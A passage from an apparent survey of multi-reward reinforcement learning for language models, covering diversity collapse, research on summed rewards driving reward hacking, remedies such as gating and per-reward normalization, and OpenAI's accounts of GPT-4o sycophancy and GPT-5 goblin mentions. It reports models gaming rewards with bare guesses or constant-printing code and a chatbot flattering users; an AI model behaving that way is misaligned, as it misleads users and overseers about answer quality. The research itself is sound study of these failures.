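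Shekhawat and colleagues first tested density scaling on a navigation task with four equally good regions. GRPO sent every attempt to one region. Density scaling sent 24% to 26% of attempts to each region, while a generative flow network was less even, with shares from 19% to 32%. The average reward was 6.96 for GRPO, 4.59 for density scaling and 3.44 for the flow network. GRPO scored highest because it stayed near the top of one peak, while sampling in proportion to reward also includes the lower-reward points around each peak.

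They then trained small language models to rewrite prompts for a fixed image generator. One reward combined an aesthetic score with a score for how well the image matched the original prompt. With Qwen3-0.6B on everyday scenes, density scaling raised the effective number of different images per prompt from 8.8 to 13.0 without reducing the match score. A simpler reward gave 1 to any image whose match score exceeded 0.2. With this reward, the effective number rose from 9.5 to 20.1, but the average match score fell from 0.26 to 0.22 as the outputs spread to images that barely passed the threshold.

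The result also depended on the width h. In a separate comparison, the effective number of images was 10 at h = 10, about 20 at h = 25, and 12 at h = 30. The measure of variety used the same image encoder as the density calculation, so part of the gain may come from differences that the encoder detects but people would not notice.

More generally, proportional sampling can produce mostly mediocre outputs when they are plentiful. If ten outputs each have a reward of 1 and a thousand each have a reward of 0.1, the thousand together get 91% of the probability. Raising rewards to a power greater than 1 before training can reduce this, but it brings back the concentration that proportional sampling was meant to avoid.

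When reward terms are added together, it is easy to overlook that a wrong answer can still earn reward from the other terms. In the earlier example of four math answers, the wrong but well-formatted one earned 0.5 for format, out of a total reward of 3 across all four answers. Sampling in proportion to reward would therefore produce it one time in six. If format raised the reward only when the answer was correct, both wrong answers would earn zero and would never be sampled. The molecule reward in the tests by Sinha and colleagues works in a similar way. It multiplies its four terms and takes the fourth root, so a molecule that scores zero on one term earns zero overall.

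## How can sensible rewards, added together, defeat the main aim?

An auxiliary reward that wrong answers can also earn may ruin a training run, even if every reward term measures exactly what it should. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on math problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for a response under 200 tokens. One test problem was to find the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. A model trained on correctness alone reached the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens. A model trained on the sum of the two rewards wrote "Answer: 1" and stopped after 8 tokens.

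Neither reward was faulty. One compared the final answer with the known solution, and the other counted tokens. The trouble came from adding them.

### A hard reward and an easy one

Li and colleagues explain the failure with a model of a single prompt and three behaviors, here called solving, guessing and doing neither. A guess is short, so it always earns the auxiliary reward, and it is correct with probability η. Solving gives a short, correct response with the same probability η. Otherwise, it gives a long response, which is correct with probability ρ.

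| Behavior | Correct, short | Correct, long | Wrong, short | Wrong, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |
| Guessing | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The compatibility η is the chance of satisfying both rewards at once. The primary success rate ρ is low when the task is hard.

Suppose ρ is 0.9 and η is 0.1. Solving then gives a correct answer 91% of the time and guessing only 10%. With one point for correctness and one for brevity, solving earns 0.91 + 0.10 = 1.01 on average, and guessing earns 0.10 + 1.00 = 1.10. In general,

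$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{guess}]-\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{solve}]=(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big[f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big]$$

where f is the rule that combines the rewards, f(1,0) is its value when one of them is earned, and f(0,0) its value when neither is. The difference is positive unless η or ρ equals 1. Guessing wins because solving sometimes fails and then earns nothing.

This shows which behavior has the higher average reward, and Li and colleagues prove that training with GRPO finds it. Their theorem covers every symmetric rule, which gives the same total when the two scores are swapped, provided that one success earns more than none and a second success does not lower the total. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's average updates push the probability of guessing toward 1 from any starting point.

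The proof uses the fact that raising one output's reward, with the rest of the group fixed, never lowers its advantage. Guessing therefore has a higher average advantage than solving at every stage. Solving can still gain at first if it is much more common, since each update is probability times advantage. Once the third behavior has nearly disappeared, though, solving has a negative advantage because its average reward is lower than that of guessing. In a simulation that began with 45% solving and 5% guessing, solving rose at first, but guessing reached 99% after about 10,000 updates.

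### When this counts as reward hacking

Whether the outcome is bad depends on what the designers wanted. If only correctness matters to them, convergence on guessing is reward hacking whenever ρ is above zero. If correctness is worth $w_P$ to them and brevity a smaller amount $w_A$, it is hacking when

$$\rho\, w_P > w_A$$

Suppose the designers value a correct answer three times as much as a short one. If ρ, the chance that solving succeeds, is above one third, guessing is the wrong outcome. If ρ is 0.2, guessing is better even by their standard, because solving usually fails and takes longer.

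The theorem assumes two yes-or-no rewards, one prompt, no KL penalty and average updates without sampling noise. It describes only the eventual outcome, which takes about a million updates in one case Li and colleagues give. Its strongest assumption is that solving produces short correct answers no more often than guessing does. A capable generator may be able to solve many problems briefly. Solving could then earn more than guessing even when the two rewards are weighted equally, and the theorem would no longer apply.

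### Why a small weight does not protect

One remedy is to give brevity a small weight. With plain average rewards, this works if the auxiliary weight is less than ρ times the primary weight. It is less reliable with GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation.

If none of the four responses in a group is correct and one is short, a brevity reward with weight 0.1 gives rewards of (0.1, 0, 0, 0). The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.0433, so the short response gets an advantage of 0.075/0.0433, or 1.73. With weight 1, the rewards are (1, 0, 0, 0), the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so the advantage is still 1.73 and the weight has no effect on it.

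A correct response in the group can keep a short wrong one from being reinforced. With rewards of (1, 0.1, 0, 0), the correct response gets a normalized advantage of +1.72 and the short wrong one gets −0.42. This protection depends on how often groups contain a correct response. A generator that solves a problem 5% of the time produces no correct answer in 66% of groups of eight, compared with 0.4% if it solves the problem half the time.

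Li and colleagues computed how small the auxiliary weight must be to be safe in their three-behavior model, with η at zero. For ρ = 0.9, any auxiliary weight below the primary weight was safe. For ρ = 0.3, the limit depended on the generator's starting behavior. If it began with 85% solving, ratios of auxiliary to primary weight up to 0.21 were safe. If it began with 60% guessing and 10% solving, it ended up guessing even at a ratio of 0.001. Real training data mix easy and hard problems, so no single weight suits all of them. Because the same network handles both, a habit of answering tersely, learned on hard problems, probably also spreads to easier ones.

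### What happened in training

The experiments used two kinds of task and two side rewards for each. In math, the side reward went either to responses under 200 tokens or to negative final answers. About 5% of the correct answers were negative, so the second reward almost always conflicted with correctness. In programming, the side reward went either to programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds or to programs that ran in under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did.

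These side rewards are synthetic. Li and colleagues chose to reward negative answers because this imitates a flaw in a grader, not because anyone wants such answers for their own sake. The brevity reward is closer to ordinary practice, though 200 tokens is a tight limit for hard math.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B for 500 steps on hard math problems, cutting responses off at 512 tokens, and tested them on 1,498 other problems. The table gives pass@4, the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts is correct. The last row shows the results with a gate, which gives credit for the side property only if the answer is correct.

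| Training reward | Brevity, 4B: pass@4 | Brevity, 4B: mean tokens | Negative answers, 4B: pass@4 | Negative answers, 1.7B: pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 | 0.140 |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 0.481 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 0.026 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 0.040 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 | 0.387 |
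| Constraint | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| Separate normalization (MO-GRPO) | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 | 0.033 |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 0.494 |

When trained on the equal sum with the brevity reward, Qwen3-4B ended up writing only the answer, in about nine tokens. It scored higher than the untrained model, but the untrained model's responses were on average almost as long as the cutoff, so many of them were probably unfinished.

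This was also mode collapse. A single attempt by the summed model was correct 20.7% of the time, and allowing four attempts raised that only to 22.0%. For the model trained on correctness alone, allowing four attempts raised the rate from 50.3% to 63.4%. The summed model must nearly always have given the same guess in all four attempts at a problem.

The average rewards show that an equal sum and a small weight fail for different reasons. When the share of correct answers is added to the share of short ones, the model trained on the equal sum scores 1.21, the gated model 1.14 and the model trained on correctness alone 0.70. The guesser trained on the equal sum was therefore the best of the three by its own reward. Training with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 also produced a guesser, but it earned only 0.28 under those weights, while the model trained on correctness alone would have earned 0.47. That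 run had settled on a behavior that was poor even by its own composite reward, as the example with four responses would suggest.

With the same reward weights, including the negative-answer reward, Qwen3-4B kept a pass@4 of 0.616, while Qwen3-1.7B fell to 0.040 and gave negative answers 99.9% of the time. The larger model may have learned to solve problems before negative answers could spread, but the experiments do not isolate the cause. Li and colleagues tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly all answers negative.

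The programming results were similar. With the 60-millisecond reward, the equal sum reduced pass@4 on Qwen3-4B from 0.593 to 0.350, while the gate kept it at 0.595. With the 3-millisecond reward, the sum gave 0.108 and the gate 0.585. Qwen3-1.7B solved no test problems when trained on the sum with the 3-millisecond reward. In one example, its program printed a constant without reading the input. The test set had only 185 problems, so small differences between methods mean little, but the differences between the sum and the gate are large.

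For a designer who counts only answers that are both correct and short, however, the brevity result was an improvement. Such answers made up 20.7% of the summed model's output, compared with 11.8% after training on correctness alone. The gate did better still, at 33.2%.

### Larger models and another model family

Two Llama models collapsed just as badly with the negative-answer reward. For Llama-3.1-8B, pass@4 was 0.873 before training, 0.075 after training with the summed rewards, and 0.936 after training with the gate.

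Results with the brevity reward were less predictable. On Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary GRPO with the equal sum collapsed to bare answers, of which at most 29% were correct. A variant that skips the division by the standard deviation learned to reason within the 128-token limit and got about 55% right. On the 8B model, the variant collapsed and ordinary GRPO did not. Short reasoning earned a higher sum than bare answers on both models, so the collapsed runs missed a better solution. The theorem does not predict this, because it assumes that solving has no such advantage. Early luck seems a more likely explanation, since behaviors that are already frequent tend to become more so during training.

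The largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could write up to 4,096 tokens, with a brevity limit of 512. With the equal sum, its median response shrank from 586 tokens to 9 early in training, then grew and kept fluctuating. It finished with 57.9% accuracy, compared with 70.8% for correctness alone and 66.3% for the gate. The gated model gave short responses at least 80% of the time, so solving problems as it did would earn about 1.46 under the equal sum. Guessing would earn less unless nearly half the guesses were right, which may be why the equal-sum model partly recovered.

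With the negative-answer reward, the same 30B model matched the correctness-only run for most of training and then fell to 4.4%, so a shorter run would have looked safe. It is unknown whether much larger models would behave the same way.

### Minimums, products and constraints

Each combination rule assigns different values to the same four outcomes.

| Rule | Wrong, long | Wrong, short | Correct, long | Correct, short |
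|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Minimum or product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gate | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Taking the minimum of two yes-or-no rewards is the same as multiplying them. A short wrong answer then gets no reward, so the theorem doesn't cover the minimum, but a long correct answer gets no reward either. In the brevity experiment, about a fifth of the bare guesses happened to be right, and these were rewarded because they were also short. A careful solution of 300 tokens got no reward, so guessing was still the easiest way to raise the reward.

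Multiplying rewards also works poorly with the negative-answer reward, because no response can satisfy both rewards when a problem's correct answer is positive. Every response in the group then gets zero, and the generator learns nothing from that problem. Only the 5% of problems with negative answers provide any training signal, and on those a negative answer always helps. Qwen3-1.7B stalled at 0.387 and Qwen3-4B collapsed to 0.051. A product is better suited to rewards that a good output can nearly always satisfy together, such as a molecule's binding strength and the ease of making it.

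Constraints replace a fixed weight with a target. Li and colleagues adapted a method designed to limit overoptimization of reward models. They required at least half the responses to earn the auxiliary reward, raising its weight while the generator was below that target and lowering it once the generator was above. The weight started at 0.5 and dropped to zero within about 20 steps after the generator passed the target, and training continued on correctness alone.

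Even so, Qwen3-4B finished with nine-token answers and a pass@4 of 0.222, so removing the incentive did not undo the collapse. This is probably because the generator had almost stopped producing worked solutions, leaving the correctness reward with none to reinforce. The target also suited negative answers poorly, since a generator that solves every problem would give them only 5% of the time. The experiment provides little evidence about constraints that instead set a minimum level of correctness.

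Two KL penalties did no better on the brevity task. With β = 0.01, Qwen3-4B still collapsed to short answers. With β = 1, it avoided this collapse, but its accuracy rose only from 4.9% before training to 5.4%. Li and colleagues did not try values in between. They also tested Pareto-guided optimal transport, a method first proposed for image generators, and it collapsed in both math settings.

### Normalizing each reward separately

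Some methods change the normalization and leave the sum alone. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, start from the observation that GRPO follows whichever reward varies most. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. MO-GRPO normalizes each reward within the group before adding them:

$$A_i=\sum_k \frac{R_{k,i}-\mathrm{mean}(R_k)}{\mathrm{std}(R_k)}$$

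Both correlations are then 0.71, and multiplying one reward by a constant no longer changes anything.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Training with GRPO raised the readability score by making the model write in the wrong language. When Llama-3.2-3B translated from English to Chinese, 68.7% of its outputs after GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after MO-GRPO, which normalizes each reward separately. Adding a large penalty for text in the wrong language reduced the figure for GRPO to 1.2%. GPT-4o-mini then preferred GRPO's translations to the original model's 71.5% of the time, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO's. Fixing the readability reward therefore removed most of the advantage of separate normalization.

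Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, argue for the same change on different grounds. Suppose a group has two responses and two yes-or-no rewards. If the responses' total rewards are 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, it gives the same advantages, although the second response satisfied both rewards. GDPO normalizes each reward separately before adding them, so the second case gives −1.41 and +1.41. It then rescales the summed advantages across the whole batch so that they do not grow with the number of rewards.

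GDPO beat GRPO in most of the tests. In a tool-calling task that rewarded correct calls and correct format, Qwen2.5-1.5B's average accuracy rose from 30.2% with GRPO to 32.8% with GDPO, and its share of correctly formatted outputs rose from 76.3% to 80.7%. Both results are averages over five runs. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (Zhu, Su and Liu, 2026) used separate normalization, with rewards for accuracy and format, to train a model that names aircraft, flowers and cars in photographs. Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points.

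Li and colleagues, by contrast, saw MO-GRPO collapse in every setting on the two Qwen models. Normalizing each reward separately does not help when no response in the group is correct, because all the correctness scores are zero and the lone short response still gets an advantage of 1.73. It can also make matters worse when short responses are rare. Suppose four of eight responses are correct and long, one is wrong and short, and three are wrong and long. If the two rewards are added with equal weight, the short wrong response gets the same advantage as each correct one. With separate normalization, it gets 1.65 and each correct response gets 0.62, because normalization gives more weight to a reward that fewer responses earn.

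The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Liu and colleagues mainly compare GDPO with GRPO, while Li and colleagues compare each method with training on correctness alone. In their math experiments, Liu and colleagues gave the side reward to responses under 4,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy on problems from AIME, a difficult high-school competition.

| Starting model | Before training (%) | GRPO (%) | GDPO (%) |
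|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 |

GDPO was better than GRPO in every row, but all three models were less accurate after GDPO than before training. On the easier problem sets, accuracy mostly held steady or rose. Liu and colleagues also report that under both methods the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered more under GDPO than under GRPO. Their runs therefore showed a mild form of the problem that ruined Li and colleagues' runs.

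The difference in severity probably comes mostly from the length limits. Most problems can be solved within 4,000 tokens, but 200 is often too few. After GDPO, DeepSeek-R1-7B answered 93.9% of problems in the MATH test set correctly and kept 99.9% of its responses within the limit. Its combined score of 1.94 was far above what a model could earn by guessing. The models were also strong at the start, and groups of 16 responses were more likely to contain a correct one. In the image task, format and accuracy hardly compete.

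In the three-behavior model, separate normalization was also safer when the rewards were more compatible. The theorem does not cover MO-GRPO, but Li and colleagues simulated it. With ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, guessing always won if η was below about 0.18. Above that, solving could also win, depending on the starting point.

Li and colleagues tested MO-GRPO but not GDPO. GDPO's extra rescaling keeps the order of the advantages, so it would not by itself stop a guess from outranking a correct answer. Treating the rewards equally is also a choice about priorities, and Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that it can be a bad one when one aim, such as safety, matters more than another, such as style.

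### Giving credit only for correct answers

A gate makes the priority explicit. The method of Li and colleagues, trust-anchored gating (TAG), uses the reward

$$R=R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}$$

where $R_P$ is the primary reward and $R_A$ the auxiliary one. With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a short correct answer 1. In the group of four without a correct answer, every reward is zero and nothing changes. Li and colleagues prove that in their three-behavior model this rule leads to solving from any starting point, for every positive λ, provided that ρ is above zero and η below 1.

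Liu and colleagues had also used a gate. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of overlong responses. When they instead gave the length reward only to correct answers, DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy on AIME with GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above its level before training. However, the share of responses over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

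Practitioners have reported the same experience. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a search agent whose side rewards covered matters such as cost and redundant steps. The repaired reward was

$$R=F_1+F_1\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(F_1)\cdot(\text{sum of the side rewards})$$

where $F_1$ is a score between 0 and 1 for the answer. The sigmoid equals 0.5 at zero, so it would not close the gate by itself. The factor $F_1$ in front of it does, and it also gives a partly correct answer partial credit for the side properties.

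Gating still has drawbacks. In the brevity experiment, it lowered pass@4 from 0.634 to 0.581 on Qwen3-4B and from 0.481 to 0.453 on Qwen3-1.7B. The generator also learned to be brief in general, not only when its answers were correct. Before training, only 2% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses were short. After gated training, 39% were both short and wrong, although that combination had received no reward.

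Even with a gate, the side reward alone decides the update when every answer in a group is correct. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) shows that when each reward is normalized separately, a correct answer with a trivial flaw can be penalized more than a wrong one. If all eight responses in a group are correct and one has a side score 0.01 below the others, normalization gives that response −2.47. In a group with four correct answers that earn the full side reward and four wrong ones, each wrong answer gets only −1.87.

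Leng and colleagues tested this by training three models on a mixture of math, code, instruction following and writing, using GDPO with gated side rewards. Removing the side rewards raised the math score by more than seven points on every model, while halving their weight helped much less. The gate in TAG has the same weakness, because normalization also turns rewards of 0.5 and 1 within an all-correct group into full-sized advantages. Li and colleagues used hard problems, which produce fewer all-correct groups, and this may be why their gated runs lost less.

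Ignoring the side score among answers with the maximum primary score can avoid this. The method of Leng and colleagues does so, and it also adjusts the side scores so that they never contradict the primary reward's ranking. On Qwen3-4B-Base, it raised the math score from 41.3 to 48.8 and the writing score from 62.3 to 68.6. However, correct math answers became longer because the reward no longer favored shorter ones.

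Gating a side bonus on the primary reward also requires a trustworthy primary reward. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) describes training without an answer key. The most common answer in a group counts as correct, and only responses that give it can earn the bonus. If that answer is wrong, only wrong responses can earn the bonus. The bonus is never more than 0.05, but the paper notes that its weight roughly cancels when all the responses agree, so the small weight does little to limit its effect in that case.

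Designers usually know which reward is primary. For cases where they do not, Li and colleagues propose training a copy of the generator on each reward alone for 300 steps and choosing the reward that moves it least from the reference model, measured by KL divergence per token. Correctness caused the least drift in all eight comparisons on the Qwen models, and the side rewards caused 2.8 to 23 times as much. But small drift is weak evidence of importance, because a reward that nearly every output already earns would hardly move the generator and would be chosen even if it represented nothing the designers care about.

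Li and colleagues leave tasks with no single primary aim to future work, and writing is close to being such a task. Leng and colleagues used a checklist of criteria as the primary reward for writing, with length and a learned quality score as side rewards. Removing the side rewards had helped a lot in math, but it lowered the writing score by more than four points on every model.

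## Where has this appeared in language models that people use?

OpenAI has published accounts of two cases in which an added reward changed ChatGPT in unintended ways. The chatbot began to flatter its users in the first case and kept mentioning goblins in the second. Other researchers have measured how much variety language models lose in training, and they disagree about how much of that loss matters.

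### Flattery in GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its chat models on many reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including a new reward term based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting flattery. The user feedback probably increased the flattery further, since people sometimes favor agreeable replies.

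Changing only the reward weights can reverse which of two outputs scores higher, as in the cleaning robot example. OpenAI did not publish the weights it used.

Before launch, the update generally did well on automated tests of behavior, but none of the tests required for deployment measured flattery. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to the reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive user results and later called that the wrong decision.

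OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and began a full rollback the next day. It then added tests for flattery to its deployment process and committed to blocking launches over behavior problems, even when the evidence is only qualitative. It also planned to offer an optional early trial of some updates and promised to give hands-on testing more weight.

This was reward hacking caused by a change in the balance of rewards. User approval was a proxy for good answers, and the model gained approval while its answers got worse. But OpenAI describes its explanation of the cause as an early assessment, and it did not report a run without the feedback term. The case was not mode collapse, since a flattering model can still give very different answers to different questions.

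### Goblins in GPT-5

In the second case, ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins more often. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, its use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). This did not look alarming at first. The increase with GPT-5.4 was larger, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in ChatGPT's other responses.

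The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which explained part of the habit. To find the rest of the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. Like the small style bonus that decides between equally correct answers, this preference could shape the output without making answers less correct.

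The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit also spread to responses without them. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. The absolute increase could still be much smaller without the instructions, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is a doubling, just like a rise from 10% to 20%.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Reinforcement learning made creature words more common in the model's outputs, and some of those outputs became training examples for later models. The examples used for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, which is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the original instructions.

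OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex as a stopgap. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, bans mentions of animals and creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the request.

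The goblin mentions were a rewarded habit that spread, and a much milder failure than the flattery. They were also far less severe than mode collapse, because answers that mention goblins can still differ in every other respect. OpenAI gives relative increases but no absolute rates, so it is hard to say how often an ordinary user would have noticed them.

### At which stage does variety disappear?

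In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early systematic comparison of a language model before and after reinforcement learning. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to imitate human summaries of Reddit posts, then trained a copy further with reinforcement learning, using a reward model fitted to human preferences and a KL penalty with β = 0.05. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts.

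After reinforcement learning, summaries of the same post varied much less, both in wording and in an embedding-based measure of meaning. A third measure, which counts how often sentences contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts also became more alike, but by much less. Initial tests on general instructions found no clear loss of variety, perhaps because the measures suit short texts better than long ones.

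Kirk and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty, which reduced performance, as expected, but also reduced variety. The formula for π* predicts that a stronger penalty will increase variety, as DeepMind had found in its red-teaming run. Training that stops short of the optimum could explain the difference, but Kirk and colleagues did not establish the cause.

Later work shows that much of the loss can occur before reinforcement learning starts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses Olmo 3, a family of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers released a copy after every training stage. The Think and Instruct versions were first trained to imitate example responses, then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model, and finally with reinforcement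 learning. The RL-Zero versions went straight to reinforcement learning.

The table shows the change in embedding-based diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the original model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

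Think learned from worked answers written by only two other models and lost most of its variety at that stage. Instruct drew on more sources and kept more variety until DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, but Instruct also started from the already narrowed Think model, so the comparison does not isolate the data's effect.

On a set of grade-school math problems, RL-Zero's versions solved between 50% and 61% on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the original model and 93% for Think. Training changed RL-Zero's success rate very little, so it is less surprising that its variety survived, and the result does not show that reinforcement learning is harmless.

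The type of measure matters here too, because a measure of wording alone would have shown a large improvement on creative writing. Think's diversity of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but its diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

### Do people prefer typical text?

Preference data may themselves favor narrow output. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who rate responses tend to prefer familiar text. They model the learned reward as

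$$R(y)=R_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where α measures the preference for text that the reference model finds likely. Putting this into the formula for π* gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Two equally good answers keep their original odds if the rewards are accurate, but a typicality bias shifts the odds toward the more common one. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, so odds of 100 to 1 become 10,000 to 1.

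To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the model used to measure typicality. These estimates use the average log-probability per token, so they cannot go directly into the formula, which uses the log-probability of the whole response. Equally correct responses can also differ in quality, and raters may have had a legitimate reason to prefer the typical one, such as finding it clearer.

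Measurements by Zhang and colleagues suggest that the bias is only one of several causes of mode collapse, although they call it a fundamental one. They measured the diversity of poems written by Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, at successive stages of its training. The score was 45.4% for the original model, 20.8% after imitation training and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the drop therefore came before the model was trained on preference data.

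They also propose a remedy that needs no training, called verbalized sampling. The user asks for several responses and the probability of each, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. On poems, stories and jokes, this raised diversity to 1.6–2.1 times its level with an ordinary request. With Tulu after DPO, it gave a diversity score of about 30%, roughly two-thirds of the original model's.

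It is less clear that the probabilities cause the improvement. Human judges rated pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One response per request | Five responses | Five responses with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list produced nearly all of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found little benefit from the probabilities on simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, a plain request for all the correct answers covered 92.8% of the known ones, and a request that included probabilities covered 87.2%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

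Either way, the model can still produce some of the variety missing from its usual answers. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot solve the problem alone, but the change they tested was stopping the Think model from reasoning before it answered. That did not restore variety, but it is only weak evidence about the effect of asking for several answers at once.

### Similar answers from different models

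Switching between models adds little variety if they give much the same answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. In the main comparison, 25 models each answered every request 50 times. Answers from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, on an embedding-based scale where unrelated texts score between 0.1 and 0.2.

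Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river, and a smaller group of answers compared it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated texts make a weak comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8.

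That removes much, but not all, of the apparent effect. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61.2% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. This is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute that the time metaphors form two clusters. They had a language model label 2,150 of the original answers and found a river in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%. Many other comparisons appeared, but each was rare. This suggests that the answers were even more concentrated on one idea than the two-cluster description implied. However, time was an unusually favorable example for showing this concentration, because it was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

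Rewording the request helped somewhat. Two wordings worked best on newer models. One cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery, and the other told it to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. With these wordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but that increase could be due to chance.

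Nobody knows how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, so the models' use of this metaphor may partly reflect human writing. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests but dropped the results because they suspected that language models had written most of them. The original comparison also included only finished models, not the same models before and after reward training, so it cannot show how much of the similarity came from rewards.

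### How much of the lost variety was useful?

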